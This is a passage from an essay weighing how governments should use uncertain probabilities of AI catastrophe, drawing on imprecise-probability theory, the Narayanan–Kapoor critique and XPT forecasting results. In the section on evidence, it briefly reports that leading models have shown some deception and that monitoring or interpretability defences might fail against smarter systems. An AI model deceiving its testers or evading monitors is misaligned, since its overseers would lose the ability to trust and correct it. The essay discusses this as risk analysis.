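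Joyce and others hold that unspecific evidence calls for a range of probabilities, even from someone who is neither lazy nor short of computing power. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) rejects this view but gives an example that makes it attractive. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. No amount of extra thought seems to favour 54% over 18%, so a range such as 10% to 80% is a tempting answer.

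A range can also represent a committee's views better than an average does. Suppose one adviser puts the chances of an AI-enabled cyberattack and an AI-enabled pandemic at 1/3 each, while another puts them at 2/3 each. Both think the two events are independent. The average for each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance that both happen would be 1/4. But the advisers put the chance that both happen at 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18, slightly more than 1/4. A government that used the averages would therefore treat the events as connected, although neither adviser thinks they are.

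Ranges also explain how someone can stay undecided when the cost of a rule changes. If a minister's probability were exactly the break-even one, cutting the cost by a single dollar would tip the decision. A minister whose range extends well to both sides of break-even could remain undecided even if the rule cost $1 billion less.

However, a government should not use the widest possible range. If it starts with every probability from 0 to 100%, it can never learn from a warning, because ordinary evidence leaves 0 at 0 and 100% at 100%, and the probabilities between them still fill the gap. By contrast, evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not would shift a range of 0.1–10% to about 1–53%.

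When all members of the set favour the same option, the choice is easy. When they disagree, the government needs a rule for choosing. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) and *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) compare the main rules.

The cautious rule, called maximin, chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the members of the set is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, bet I has an expected value of $30 on every member, while bet II's could be as low as $0. Bet IV's is $60 on every member, while bet III's could be as low as $30. Maximin therefore chooses I over II and IV over III, as many people do.

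A more permissive rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one member of the set. It allows both I and II, since blue may be more or less likely than red. The post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a similar rule, maximality, which excludes an option only if some other option beats it under every member. Other rules compare regret across scenarios.

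### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga argues that no such rule works, and that perfectly rational people must therefore have exact probabilities. Imagine someone who cares only about money and thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%. They know that they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected value across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
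| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | $5 |

Each bet has a negative expected value under some of the probabilities in the set, so it seems reasonable to refuse either of them. But someone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed $5. Someone with a single probability never refuses both. They accept bet A if they think rain is less than 60% likely and bet B if they think it is more than 40% likely, and at least one of these must be true.

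Elga considers several ways to defend having a range of probabilities and rejects them all. People could bet as if their probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then they might as well have an exact probability. They could narrow their range whenever they act, but putting on a raincoat is no reason to think rain more likely. Or they could plan to accept bet B whenever they refuse bet A. Elga replies that someone who has refused A faces the same possible gains and losses from B as someone who was never offered A, so rationality can't require different choices from them.

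In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that the argument fails against maximin if people think ahead. Mahtani (2016) shows why in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. A cautious person who has accepted A will also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone could be worth −$5. If the same person has refused A, they will also refuse B, which alone could be worth −$7.50. The choice at the start is therefore between $5 and nothing, so the cautious person accepts both bets. Elga still objects that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

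Mahtani also objects that people with imprecise probabilities often decide on a whim, and might accept a bet but refuse the same bet five minutes later. They can't plan around their own choices if they can't predict them.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends imprecise probabilities against Elga more directly, arguing that a rule for choosing can be legitimate even if it permits someone to refuse both bets. The blog post *Combining Bets* (2008) suggests a middle position on a very similar pair of bets: someone may refuse either one, but not both when they are offered together. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even if Elga were right about decisions, he would not have shown that a range misdescribes what someone believes.

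Elga's argument is more useful as a guide to how governments should make decisions than to what they should believe. Governments often split decisions between departments, which can lead to the mistake Elga describes. One ministry might refuse to fund AI infrastructure because AI may prove too dangerous to use, while another refuses to fund safety research because AI may prove harmless. If funding both programmes would leave the government better off in either case, refusing both gives up a certain gain. The government can avoid this by assessing the programmes together, which doesn't require anyone to name a single probability. It can also publish the rule it will use for later choices. That would answer part of Mahtani's objection, at least until voters elect a government that prefers another rule.

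### What a range settles

Suppose the government's advisers can agree only that the probability of AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%. If the $200 billion rule removes a tenth of the risk, its expected benefit is $440 billion at the bottom of the range and $44 trillion at the top. The rule breaks even at a probability of 0.045%, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost throughout the range. The government should therefore adopt it whether it decides by maximin, E-admissibility or maximality, and doesn't need a single probability.

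If the rule removes only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability is about 4.5%, which is inside the range. The expected benefit is $4.4 billion at the bottom of the range and $440 billion at the top. E-admissibility and maximality allow the government to choose either way. Maximin favours the rule, because the worst case with or without it is a 10% risk, and at 10% the rule is worth its cost. But if the top of the range were 4%, maximin would reject the rule. Under maximin, the most pessimistic adviser would in effect make the decision, and the others would have good reason to ask why that adviser's estimate belongs in the range.

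The government could also study how much of the risk the rule would remove. With the same cost and loss, the rule is worth its cost at every probability from 0.1% to 10% if it removes more than about 4.5% of the risk, and at none of them if it removes less than about 0.045%. Narrowing the range of probabilities could change the decision only if the rule's effect lies between those limits. It may be easier for engineers to show that the effect lies outside them than for forecasters to agree on p(doom).

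This depends on the bottom of the range as well as the top. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk passes easily if the risk is 0.1% but fails if it is 0.04%. The public's median estimate is far lower, at 1 in 30 million. A government that uses the range to justify the rule needs a reason to exclude probabilities below 1 in 2,200 (about 0.045%).

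## Ask what justifies the figure: the case that AI extinction estimates are too unreliable for policy

A government could rule out probabilities below 1 in 2,200 if it had good evidence that the risk is higher. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no estimate of the risk, high or low, has an adequate basis. In their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they first consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, listeners would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who state a p(doom) should face the same question.

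They argue that today's figures have too little evidence behind them, and that a government needs a better justification than a hunch before it restricts what people may do. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events, and largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of the practice. They also accept that forecasts of AI catastrophe could in theory become good enough to use.

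### Counting similar cases

People usually justify a probability by counting what happened in similar cases, known as a reference class. How well this works depends on how similar the cases are. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Insurers' estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past drivers, which is good enough for setting premiums. No country had left the euro when people were forecasting a Greek exit in 2015, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that an exit would resemble other failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. For AI extinction, people have suggested extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

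They admit that uniqueness is a matter of degree, which raises the question of why the cutoff for usable forecasts should fall just short of AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by pointing to nuclear war, which governments prepare for even though its probability is hard to estimate. The middle half of forecasts on Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. A single nuclear conflict in 80 years gives forecasters little evidence, and no sensible forecaster would stick to that historical rate if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on live television.

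The comparison is fair, but the AI experts' estimates in the XPT varied far more. The middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, compared with a factor of 2.5 for the Metaculus forecasts.

A long record can also be inadequate for estimating extinction risk, as the blogger titotal shows with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and found that the number of deaths follows a power law, a regular pattern in which larger attacks are rarer. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation needs seven more. The pattern's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over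 the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. AI has caused too few deaths even to establish a trend, and a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

### Calculating from a theory

When there are too few cases to count, a good theory can sometimes make an estimate possible. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. They can then combine the two to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

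Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far more tenuous than the asteroid model, and the estimate doesn't address whether people would keep control. Even the asteroid calculation relies partly on judgment, because, as titotal notes, we have no reliable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid.

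Estimates of AI extinction risk have to rest almost entirely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons XPT forecasters gave and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One scenario was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Forecasters also have to allow for the chance that their own reasoning is wrong, and no model can be used to estimate the probability of its own error.

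This last point counts against confident low figures too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is giving the probability *if the argument is sound*. Suppose an adviser has an argument that puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 in 30 million. The government thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is 5%. The possible mistake adds 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, to the risk. That is 15,000 times the adviser's figure, and slightly above the 0.045% at which the $200 billion rule breaks even.

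The 1% and the 5% are also guesses, so this doesn't prove that the rule is worth its cost. But it gives the government a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the risk is below 1 in 2,200, because that person must either be almost certain of their argument or think the risk would be small even if the argument failed.

### From measurements to extinction

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) distinguishes the final probability from the intermediate quantities that researchers can measure. During the Covid pandemic, hospitals counted admissions and severe cases. Epidemiologists put these counts into models and could then check the models' predictions against actual deaths. If someone in early 2020 had put the fatality rate at 10% when it was nearer 1%, the hospital data would have exposed the mistake. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its testers or how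 often a safety technique fails, but they have no tested model that turns such results into a probability of extinction.

The essay's test for a useful probability is whether outcomes can show it to be wrong. Someone who gives a 30% chance of AI extinction can say, if AI turns out well, that they always thought this was more likely. The same is true of any single forecast, since a dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain. The Cosmos Institute accepts this, but argues that weather forecasters differ because they make hundreds of forecasts, whose overall accuracy can be checked.

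Forecasters could meet part of the objection by saying in advance how a measurement would change their estimate. Suppose a forecaster now says 10% and thinks a safety technique is equally likely to pass or still fail a given test in 2028. The forecaster will move to 5% if it passes and to 15% if it fails. Other people can check the forecast about the test, but not whether a failure should raise the estimate to 15% or 50%. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman of Metaculus similarly defends forecasts about AI progress because people can track who gets them right.

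### Reasons to expect inflated figures

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors in these figures make them too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they can reasonably worry that such a powerful technology might end badly. Colleagues then reinforce the belief, especially in the AI safety community, where a high p(doom) can also signal loyalty. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to become forecasters, because many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and takes existential risk seriously.

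The evidence for selection is ambiguous. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a survey finding that experts' disagreement partly reflects how familiar they are with the main arguments about AI safety. This could be because worried people seek out the arguments, or because the arguments are good and persuade those who read them.

The last reason for inflated estimates is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for wrongly calling an event impossible, but almost none for saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, and that this habit would be hard to detect from a track record.

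This is less of a problem than it seems for a government that weighs expected costs and benefits. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the logarithmic score rewards reporting the average, about 3.4%. The average is also the right number for calculating an expected loss, because the 10% possibility contributes far more to that loss than the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards the average, but object that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by someone's true belief. They may be right, but the $200 billion rule would still require the average.

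They acknowledge that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive and leave them out. They justify this by saying that people use high estimates to argue for restricting freedom, so those are the estimates that need defending. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof but a bad way to estimate a probability, because correcting only the errors that make a figure too high will produce one that is too low.

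The errors titotal describes can make an estimate too high or too low. Someone who wants to sound humble might give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong enough to survive the later ones, and an 80% chance at each stage would have given him 26%. Carlsmith acknowledges a related problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he multiplies the probabilities of several premises. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result.

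The blogger's other sources of uncertainty include anchoring on the first number people hear, copying respected thinkers, and the lack of any natural limit on how small a probability can be. Together they are a good reason to distrust p(doom) figures, but a government can't tell from them whether to adjust the figures up or down.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restricting the open release of AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. The restriction would harm the people and companies that benefit from those models, and because they couldn't opt out of the law, the government would owe them an explanation. Telling them that experts put the risk at 10% would be a poor explanation if the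 experts couldn't explain the figure. On this view, even an accurate forecaster's estimate would not be enough unless others could follow the reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, applies the argument to California's 2024 AI safety bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars who, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, mainly thought the government was exceeding its authority based on unconvincing arguments.

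One reply is that governments can't avoid contested expert judgment. The philosopher Price (2024) points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the probabilities in cost-benefit analysis are often imprecise and disputed, and that officials have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, nobody had launched enough shuttles to measure the risk. NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' judgment was far better than nothing, although they understood the shuttle in a way that nobody yet understands superintelligence.

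The AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their standard to their own concerns. They want governments to act on AI's threat to social trust and its role in discrimination, though nobody has a precise model of either and reasonable people dispute both. This reply works against their demand for models but is weaker against the legitimacy argument, which requires a strong justification only when a policy restricts someone's freedom. Paying for research or supporting journalism doesn't restrict freedom in the same way.

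Leaving companies alone can also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, those people share the danger and could reasonably reject a policy that allows it. Preventing harm to others is one of the most widely accepted reasons for limiting freedom, so people can't use the principle to settle the dispute unless they first agree on whether the danger is real.

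Unreliable probabilities also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion. In a 2024 essay, they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably *increase* existential risk. *AI as Normal Technology* gives their reasons. If only a few companies have powerful AI, many products will share the same weaknesses, and few outside researchers will have the access they need to study safety. These mechanisms are plausible, but the AI Futures Project can offer opposing ones. For example, it argues that a government can tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies.

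Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it is uncertain whether AI policies would help or harm, as well as by how much. If the experts' arguments are too weak to show that the risk is 3%, they are also too weak to show that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on restrictions raising the risk, because under that argument those who want restrictions must justify them even if they would do no harm.

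### A low bar for warnings

Price puts the burden of proof on those who would ignore the risk. His slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

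Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. By that standard, anyone who wants to dismiss the risk would need to be extraordinarily sure of being right. Price thinks a 2023 editorial in *Nature* ignored this when it dismissed warnings about existential risk as fearmongering.

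*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument with a higher threshold. It holds that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop a technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. This requires estimating how likely people are to build the technology, but not how likely it is to kill us.

One objection to a low bar is that anyone could stop a bridge or a vaccine by alleging that it might end the world. Price answers that we should consider who is raising the alarm, and in the case of AI they include leading researchers such as Stuart Russell. Price also argues that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, but this won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject those figures. The first answer is better, though being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting extinction,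 and Price accepts that there are prominent people on both sides.

Much of the conflict disappears once we ask what the warning would justify. A hospital will run a cheap test on slight evidence of a heart attack, but a surgeon needs much more before opening the patient's chest. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety without sharing its founder's level of concern. He did not know how worried he should be, but he thought the stakes were high enough that many people should be trying to find out. Price's argument is strong enough to support that sort of response, but whether it supports a ban is less clear.

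A warning from serious scientists may be enough to justify the $200 billion rule if the rule makes developers test their models and report the results. But if it takes away models that hospitals and small companies already rely on, they can fairly ask for better evidence.

### Whether evidence can move the estimates

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there is little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about AI extinction, so forecasters mostly keep the views they started with. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative risk". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before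 further measurements settled whether it would. They now think research could provide some of the missing evidence, but they still doubt it will reconcile the two camps.

The AI Futures Project objects that people who call a risk speculative tend to act as if it were zero. It cites some commentators who, in early March 2020, thought a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. This single example was chosen with hindsight, and the group itself mentions the 1910 comet scare as a possible counterexample. The objection also overstates Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they want governments to fund research on AI's risks and prepare for shocks.

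AI has become much more capable since 2024, and some people have changed their minds. Carlsmith's estimate had already risen from about 5% to over 10% in the year after he published his report, though he called his probabilities unstable. Chivers described Paul Christiano's September 2026 warning as what Christiano *now* thought. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, had won a Fields Medal that summer and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research. He saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried about extinction.

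However, progress in AI can change an estimate only by a limited amount. The adviser mentioned earlier thought there was a 50% chance that someone builds advanced AI by 2100 and a 20% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. A sceptic might agree with the first number but put the second at 0.5%.

| | If advanced AI is 50% likely | If it is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 10% | 19% |
| Sceptic | 0.25% | 0.48% |

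Rapid progress nearly doubles both figures, but the adviser's is still 40 times the sceptic's. To close the gap, they would need evidence about whether people can control advanced AI.

Both camps also expected some of this progress. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and others from the two sides agreed that AI would probably reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, while still failing at some routine tasks in 2029. AI systems have already largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. This is faster than a reader might have guessed, but it favours neither camp. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading too much into a single model, and said that readers who had moved towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. An impressive model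 is also a poor reason to move away from their view, since their thesis is mainly about how slowly people put AI to use.

The two sides interpret the existing evidence about control differently. Researchers have observed some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception. The AI Futures Project expects such methods to fail against a system much more intelligent than its makers. Tests on today's models can't easily settle this disagreement because it is about models that don't exist yet.

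Accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of the future doesn't commit anyone to a low p(doom) either. They describe *AI as Normal Technology* as their view of the median outcome, the middle of the range of possibilities, and they assign no probabilities to other outcomes. A minister could agree with the whole paper and still think there was a 10% chance of catastrophe.

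## Check the forecasters' records

A minister can reasonably rely on forecasters who can't fully explain their figures, provided their earlier figures proved accurate. This is the main defence that regular forecasters give for using probabilities. They accept that much of their reasoning is judgment, but point out that anyone can later score a number, compare it with other people's numbers and learn from the mistakes, which nobody can do with a phrase like "a real possibility".

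### What numbers add to words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of bringing down Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tells this story and then tests whether precise numbers are more accurate than such phrases.

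Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The project won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), its best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

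Friedman and colleagues rounded each number to the middle of the category that a verbal expression would cover. With two categories, for example, every forecast below 50% became 25%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became, on average across the questions:

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 15% worse | 6% worse | 0.5% worse |
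| All forecasters | 31% worse | 12% worse | 2% worse |
| Superforecasters | 562% worse | 236% worse | 40% worse |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters each year, lost the most accuracy from rounding. Their percentage losses were so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Someone who gives 5% to an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, 25 times as high.

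These results are strong evidence against using phrases like "we judge that", which mean little more than that something is more likely than not. They are much weaker evidence against using a scale of seven well-defined phrases, which made most forecasters only very slightly less accurate. But the lowest phrase on the official US intelligence scale covers everything up to 5%, so it would describe both the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI and the AI experts' 3%.

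Only the best forecasters clearly gained from precision when forecasting low probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% to 7%, the superforecasters' scores worsened by 86% on average. Across all forecasters, the same rounding slightly improved the score on the median question.

The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average. Precision helped at every horizon the researchers could examine, but they say they can't tell from the data whether it helps with forecasts several years ahead. The events were also familiar kinds, such as elections, economic growth and weapons tests.

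### Hickman's reply to the sceptics

Molly Hickman, who previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks probabilities are useful even for unprecedented events. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* she imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given this a 1% chance and raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The worrier had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. Their probabilities show how much a given event would surprise each of them.

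The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of learning that the risk is one in a thousand already implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. This supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Her real example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, *Foreign Policy* said in a headline that Moscow probably wouldn't move on Ukraine, while Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

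Hickman chose this case knowing how it ended, and at the end of January the forecasters still put the chance of an invasion below 50%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study that gives better evidence. It covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

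Hickman suggests finding out who is repeatedly wrong about short-run AI progress and trusting them less on the larger questions. This assumes that people who predict AI's progress well also understand its dangers, which the XPT offers a way to check.

### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which describes these stages, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but accepts that they may be wrong.

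The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Permanent disempowerment didn't count as either if people survived it. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
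| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The medians don't show how widely forecasters within each group disagreed. Even the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' answers spanned many orders of magnitude.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk and through a forum for effective altruists. According to its full report, as quoted in comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, while only a fifth of the superforecasters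 did. The 3% is therefore the median estimate of a few dozen specialists who were willing to spend months on the subject, and other AI researchers might have given a different figure.

### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions that would resolve after 2030. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

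Reciprocal scoring is based on the idea that careful people who study the same evidence should reach similar answers, so thinking hard about the question is a good way to predict what others will say. There is some evidence that people who do well at it also make more accurate short-run forecasts. But it can also reward people for knowing what their colleagues think. A superforecaster who believes the risk is 10%, but knows that most of the others will say about 0.4%, will score well by predicting 0.4%, whether or not the others are right.

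The participants with the highest reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, but these groups had only 16 and five members. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the lower estimates are right.

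Even if the lower estimates are right, the $200 billion rule passes when it removes a tenth of the risk, because its break-even probability is then 0.045%, about half the estimated 0.088%.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger 2023) describes it as a puzzle that participants hardly converged, even though they exchanged millions of words and had a financial reason to persuade one another. The later journal article by Karger and colleagues suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when no result would show they were wrong. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

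Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took over a week to arrive and the details of the question were forgotten by then. Another missed having calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later discussion the institute organised between people whose estimates were even further apart, at 20% and 0.12%.

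### What has happened since

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and these experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who did about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

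Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tests were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
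| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress, though they amount to fewer than four separate tests because faster progress in AI made all of them more likely. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

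In climate technology, experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Because superforecasters also overestimated progress in climate technology, their underestimates on the AI questions don't show that they are too conservative in general.

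Two simple methods, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. A method that always predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero every year, and would be right every year until extinction happened.

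Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. The medians may have been more accurate than assuming no change, but there is no sign that they were more accurate than extending the trend. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it can't remove an error that most of the group shares. At least one group in the XPT must have had a large shared error about extinction, since the two groups' medians are so far apart.

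The institute also tested the idea behind Hickman's suggestion by checking whether participants who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. For every risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. With only 38 questions and such similar scores, the test could have missed a modest relationship. For now, a government can't use these scores to choose between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

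### Faster progress and greater danger

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. When a system wins Olympiad gold years earlier than they expected, that shows AI is more capable than they thought, but not that humans will lose control of it, or that it could kill everyone if that happened.

A survey after the tournament suggests that forecasters would give extinction a higher probability if they expected faster AI progress. Hadshar reports that it asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. These figures may slightly overstate the rise, because the follow-up question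 asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI.

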